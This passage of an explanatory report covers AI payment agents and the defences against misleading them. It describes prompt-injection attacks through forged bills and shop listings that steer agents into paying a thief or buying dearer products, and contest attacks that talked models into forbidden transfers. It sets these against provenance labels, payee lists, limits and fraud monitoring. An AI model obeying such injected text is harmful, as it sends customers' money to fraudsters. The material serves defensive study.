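| Assembles a cart that differs from what the shop displayed | 56% | 50 |
| Chooses a more expensive product | 73.3% | 90 |

The first two attacks leave evidence that software can check, such as a price that differs from the listing, but the third does not. Louck and colleagues ran their checks on 68 carts from successful attacks of the third kind and rejected none. Each cart contained a genuine product at its listed price. The signatures correctly covered the transaction, but not how the agent had chosen the product.

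Larger models were not reliably safer. The third attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. A model can therefore resist the attack, but a payment protocol can't assume that every customer's agent will.

In direct mode, the customer sees the chosen product before signing, but may never see the cheaper one that the agent rejected. Louck and colleagues therefore propose asking for confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, but not the eight where the request had included a budget.

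The rule misses a steered choice that costs no more than the alternative, and it only works if the customer reads the question before agreeing. It also wouldn't help with a forged boiler bill, because there is no second product to compare. If AP2 covered such a bill, the landlord could sign a valid mandate to pay €4,000 to a thief.

### Tracking where an account number came from

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps a record of where each detail of an action came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of an email. If the landlord asked a CaMeL agent to pay the heating firm's bill, the steps would be similar:

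1. A privileged model reads the landlord's request, but not the bill. It writes a short program to find the bill, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It retrieves the bill and labels it as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model reads the bill and returns the account number and amount. Both keep the untrusted label.
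4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which may allow the payment, block it or require the landlord's approval.

Text on the bill can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the bill, but it can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this "within-tool hijacking", where the agent uses a permitted tool with a sensitive detail that the attacker has changed. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter catch this.

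*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that blocks a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. In that system, a value calculated from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally states the guarantee that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted. This guarantee does not cover a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email, which keeps its untrusted label.

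A strict version of this policy would also block payment of the landlord's genuine bill, because its account number also comes from a document. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL greatly reduced the number of banking requests that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

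A more flexible policy allows payments to known recipients and asks the user about the rest. This means more questions, and the CaMeL paper warns that users may tire of them and approve everything. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

The labels could at least make each question more informative. The system could show the landlord that the account number came from this bill and differs from the one in his records, instead of only asking him whether to pay €4,000. He would then have a specific reason to phone the heating firm.

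CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any of it runs. It can reject a program that breaks a policy and ask the model to repair it. Its policies can also require one step before another, so a company could use such a policy to require a call-back before any payment to a changed account. The company would still need a reliable record that the call took place.

When a system divides work between several agents, a label is useful only if it stays attached to an account number that one agent passes to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to preserve labels between agents. Its experiments used only a trivial security policy, though, so they didn't test how well a payment rule would work across agents.

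CaMeL's labels record where data came from, but the source itself can be wrong. If a thief changed the account number in the supplier record last month and the policy marks that record as trusted, CaMeL will treat the thief's number as trusted too. The company therefore has to check changes to the record as carefully as it checks payments.

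## Transaction limits, approved payees and fraud monitoring

A transaction limit caps the amount or number of payments. Software outside the model enforces it, so it restricts how much a thief receives even if the thief's account number gets past the name check, the customer and the supplier record without anyone noticing.

A bank can also restrict whom an agent may pay and monitor its payments for signs of fraud. In the published tests, a fixed payee list worked much better than monitoring. EU and UK law are both unclear about who bears the loss if every control fails and the fraudster has deceived only the customer's agent.

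### Where the limit is enforced

A developer can tell a model never to send more than €500. The model receives the rule as text and will usually follow it, but injected text may lead it to request a larger payment.

If the bank enforces the limit, its software compares the requested amount with 500 and refuses anything higher. The software doesn't process the bill or the conversation, so no text in either can affect the comparison. An attacker would have to change the limit or find a way to bypass it.

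Suppose the landlord's bank limits his agent to €500 per payment and €1,000 per day. Injected text misleads the agent on the Saturday morning of a three-day weekend, and nobody checks the account until Tuesday. The agent can send two payments of €500 on each of the three days, so the landlord loses at most €3,000. The per-payment limit alone would not cap the loss, since forty payments of €500 come to €20,000.

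The maximum loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops the agent. An alert that reaches the landlord on Saturday evening would save him as much as cutting the daily limit by two thirds. This calculation assumes that every way of paying counts towards the same limit. A card with a separate limit would increase the maximum loss, and so would an attack that began on Friday evening, because the agent could spend up to Friday's limit too.

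A limit this low would also block the genuine €4,000 boiler bill, which the landlord would have to approve separately.

A cap on an agent's payments doesn't limit the harm it can do without making a payment. For example, an agent can leak a year of bank statements. A false login request like the one at bunq could give a thief the customer's own access, which the agent's limit doesn't cover. And if an agent puts a false account number in a supplier record, the company's ordinary payment system may later send far more to that account than the agent could have sent.

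### Five payment policies in APort Vault

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured the effect of checking a payment agent's transfers outside the model. In a public contest that began in March 2026, people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into breaking its policy. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one design, every transfer the model requested went through if the simulated account could cover it. In the other, ordinary software first checked each transfer against a written policy and blocked any that broke it.

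Each attack came from one of five policy levels.

| Level | Whom the agent could pay | Maximum payment | Runs in which the model alone requested a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved recipients | $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved recipient | $500, plus a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved recipient, with an audit code | $1,000 | 79.4% |
| 5 | Nobody | None | 25.3% |

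The high figure at Level 4 does not mean that the models failed, because they were instructed to make documented payments to the approved recipient and nearly all the requests named that recipient. At Level 5, the model was instructed to call the payment tool and told that a guard would intercept the call, so that level tests only the guard. Level 1 allowed any recipient. The useful comparison is therefore between Levels 2 to 4.

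| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The zero result is unsurprising, because software that correctly compares each recipient with a list will not pay anyone else unless something bypasses it. Permitted payments continued at about the same rate, which is more informative because it means the check did not work by blocking everything.

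The 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Because the failures had so few independent sources, Uchibeke puts the upper limit for the outside check's failure rate at 0.38% of sessions. One group of attacks caused 111 of the failures by getting models to wrongly treat the recipient as already verified. The outside check was unaffected because it looked up the recipient again.

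Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient even without the check, but Uchibeke argues that a bank shouldn't rely on one of them. No attack succeeded against more than five models, so a model's resistance to these attacks is weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

APort Vault is better evidence for approved payee lists than for limits. At Levels 2 to 4, the check refused 187 transfer requests, 148 because of the recipient and only 13 for exceeding a limit. The attackers chatted with the agent directly, whereas a payer or supplier would have to reach it through a record. Uchibeke included no honest customers, so the results don't show how often the check would block a genuine payment. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has released the data, so other researchers can recount the payments.

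### Who can edit the payee list

An approved payee list is a fixed set of recipients that a bank allows a customer to pay. If a landlord's list contains the heating firm's account number, the bank will block payment of a forged boiler bill that gives a different number. A list of names alone would give less protection, because a thief can copy the firm's name.

An approved-payee list doesn't show whether the customer owes the money. A supplier on the list can still overcharge the customer or bill them twice, and an attacker may be able to trigger an unwanted payment to an approved payee.

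A list of approved payees gives little protection if the agent can edit it. The assistant that Positive Security tested could add payees. An agent with that ability might add a thief's account from a forged bill and then pay it, and the payment would pass the bank's check because the account was on the list. A safer design lets the agent propose a payee but requires the customer to confirm it in the bank's own app.

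A delay gives the customer time to catch a bad entry. Suppose the bank notifies the landlord of each new payee and holds the first payment for 24 hours. The agent that went wrong on Saturday morning can't pay the thief until Sunday, which reduces the maximum loss from €3,000 to €2,000. If the landlord reads the notification on Saturday, he loses nothing. The delay would be a nuisance when he needs to pay an emergency plumber the same day.

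Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A new payee alone would not necessarily meet that test.

### Limits that customers set themselves

The EU's instant payments regulation requires banks to let customers, on request, set a limit on instant euro transfers. The limit can apply per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any order that exceeds it. For someone who uses an agent, the daily limit is the better choice because it caps the total sent each day.

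This right covers only instant transfers, so an agent might still be able to send an ordinary one. Customers may also change the limit at any time before placing an order, and an agent logged in as the customer could do the same unless the bank asks for a second factor.

New EU payment rules, which are not yet in force, would require payment companies to offer spending limits and blocking features, PYMNTS reports. The technology vendor Binar describes a waiting period before a changed limit takes effect, modelled on Dutch banks that wait four hours. Lawmakers wanted to give people time to think when a fraudster is pressing them to raise a limit. The same wait would stop a misled AI agent from raising the limit and emptying the account a minute later. But a four-hour wait helps only if somebody notices the change in that time, which is less likely over a long weekend.

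### Corrections to a batch of payments

Companies often pay many suppliers in one batch, and some details may change after a manager approves it. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a payer who approves a batch and a limited number of possible corrections in advance, then leaves an agent to send the payments. They assume an attacker fully controls the agent and calculate how much money could go to the wrong recipients.

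One example has four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one replacement for each payment, but allows only one replacement in total. The payer then decides to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision. Every payment available to the attacker has a valid signature and an approved recipient, so the usual checks can't show which ones belong to the current plan.

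One possible control is a cap on the total value of replacement payments. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the payer could not correct the largest payment. But the three small replacements also add up to 12 units, so the attacker can make all three and send the other 12 units to the old recipient, which misdirects the whole batch of 24 units.

Zheng and colleagues propose allowing only one replacement instead. The attacker can then misdirect the 12-unit payment and one 4-unit payment, for a total of 16. No rule that still allows every approved correction can do better with the same information. Those payments would have been right if the payer had chosen to correct the 4-unit payment, and the payment system can't yet tell which choice the payer made.

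The improvement over a cap on value varied with the data. For batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter could change, the worst-case loss fell by 16% to 17% with amounts from simulated bank transactions, and by 10% to 13% with amounts from a set of test scenarios. When Zheng and colleagues kept those scenarios in their original form, the loss fell by only 2.7%. The two controls perform equally well if all the payments are the same size or if the payer allows corrections to half of them or more.

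The assumptions probably matter more to a company than these percentages. Someone other than the agent must decide which recipients and replacements to approve. If a forged bill puts a thief's account among the replacements, the thief becomes an approved recipient. All payment methods must also share one counter, and renewing the agent's permission must not reset it. Zheng and colleagues recommend verifying the current plan before a payment is due whenever the system can do so, because this eliminates wrong payments in their model.

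### Fraud monitoring when agents spend

Banks and payment companies also check individual payments for fraud, often by comparing them with the customer's usual behaviour. Agents make this harder because they don't behave like people. In Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*, the head of the Payments Association, a trade body, says fraud systems built around human behaviour are "misfiring on legitimate agent traffic".

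In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested how well software detects 20 kinds of fraud against agents that buy online services. They used synthetic traffic, with prices and failure rates based on real payments. They set their own detector to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and it flagged 6.5% in the test. The table shows some of the results.

| What happened in the session | Share flagged |
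|---|---|
| The agent's claimed identity did not match its verified one | 100% |
| The seller provoked repeat payments for the same thing | 100% |
| A payment exceeded the agent's own limit | 90% |
| The agent divided a large payment into smaller ones | 53% |
| The agent obeyed an injected instruction | 38% |
| Someone substituted a different payee | 6% |
| A genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
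| Nothing was wrong | 6.5% |

The detector did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds, including the substituted payee, the kind most like a forged boiler bill. Each figure comes from only about 30 sessions and could be off by 19 percentage points, but even at the favorable end of that range, the detector would miss most substitutions. Checking payments against a complete list of approved account numbers would catch them, though an agent that buys from hundreds of unfamiliar services may not have such a list.

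Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices also change between the quote and the payment. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of it would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

Somebody also has to review each flagged payment. The median payment in the data was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. The detector began to save more than it cost when the median payment reached about five cents. Reviewing a suspicious €4,000 payment is clearly affordable, so the cost of review is a problem for agents that make tiny purchases but not for the landlord's boiler payment.

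Both researchers work at Gordon AI. Their results are for one detector on one payment system, where nobody can reverse a payment. A bank with years of data on its customers and payees might do better, but the simulated fraudsters did not adapt to the detector, whereas real ones would.

Where payments are reversible, Srivastava and Paul expect the main fraud to be customers instead falsely claiming that their agent acted without permission. Such claims could be hard to disprove because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from the United States.

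### Who bears the loss

The law firm Ashurst explains that, under the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has kept these rules.

EU and UK rules differ on scams in which the customer authorises the payment. Current EU law gives no general right to a refund for these, although a bank can be liable if it fails to check the payee's name properly. The UK's reimbursement scheme covers many consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer. When the scheme began, its limit was £85,000 per claim.

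These rules can fail to cover a payment made by an agent. If a forged bill deceives only the agent, the customer may not have consented to that particular payment, but nobody deceived the customer into making it.

| What happened | Likely position under current rules |
|---|---|
| A thief obtains the customer's login through a false request and makes a payment | Unauthorised in the EU and the UK, so the bank normally refunds it |
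| The customer approves a draft that contains a thief's account number | Probably authorised; no general refund in the EU, but a UK consumer may have a claim under the scam scheme |
| The agent pays a thief within a budget the customer set | Unclear in both |
| The agent exceeds the customer's budget or instructions | Arguably unauthorised, but the bank may have no record of the instructions |

The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who gives an AI agent £100 a month to spend. The customer has approved a budget but no specific payment, so it is hard to say which payments are unauthorised. Malcolm Dowden, an AI law expert at the firm, expects UK disputes to depend on the interaction between existing rules on the payer's consent, keeping to the provider's terms, and liability for unauthorised payments. The rule about terms could hurt customers who have broken their bank's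 terms by giving an outside agent their password.

Some agents may work through a payment initiation firm, a regulated company that starts payments from a customer's bank account. Such a firm remains responsible for what its systems do, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, but it is unsettled who has "initiated" a payment when an agent acts autonomously.

The coming EU rules may shift the focus from the customer's consent to the bank's controls. They link refunds to a failure to monitor transactions, according to an article on Mondaq, and PYMNTS reports that a provider without adequate fraud prevention would bear all of the customer's losses. A customer whose agent paid a thief could argue that the bank should have stopped the payment. It is unclear what counts as adequate monitoring of an agent.

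Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as subscription charges, can skip customer authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, concludes that under the new rules an agent's purchase at the customer's request would not qualify for that exemption.

These rules will not apply for some time. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but a few days later Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

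In March 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, the government asked whether the law on authentication, consent and liability should change (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). By October, the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November guidance, the FCA warned firms that some agent products may need authorisation from the start (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

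None of these steps determines who pays when a fraudster tricks an agent. The think tank RUSI was still asking that question in December, in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* UK merchants also disagree on the answer. In the survey that Retail Gazette covered, 24% said liability for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent would depend on the circumstances, 21% favoured sharing the loss, and 18% would make the AI vendor pay.
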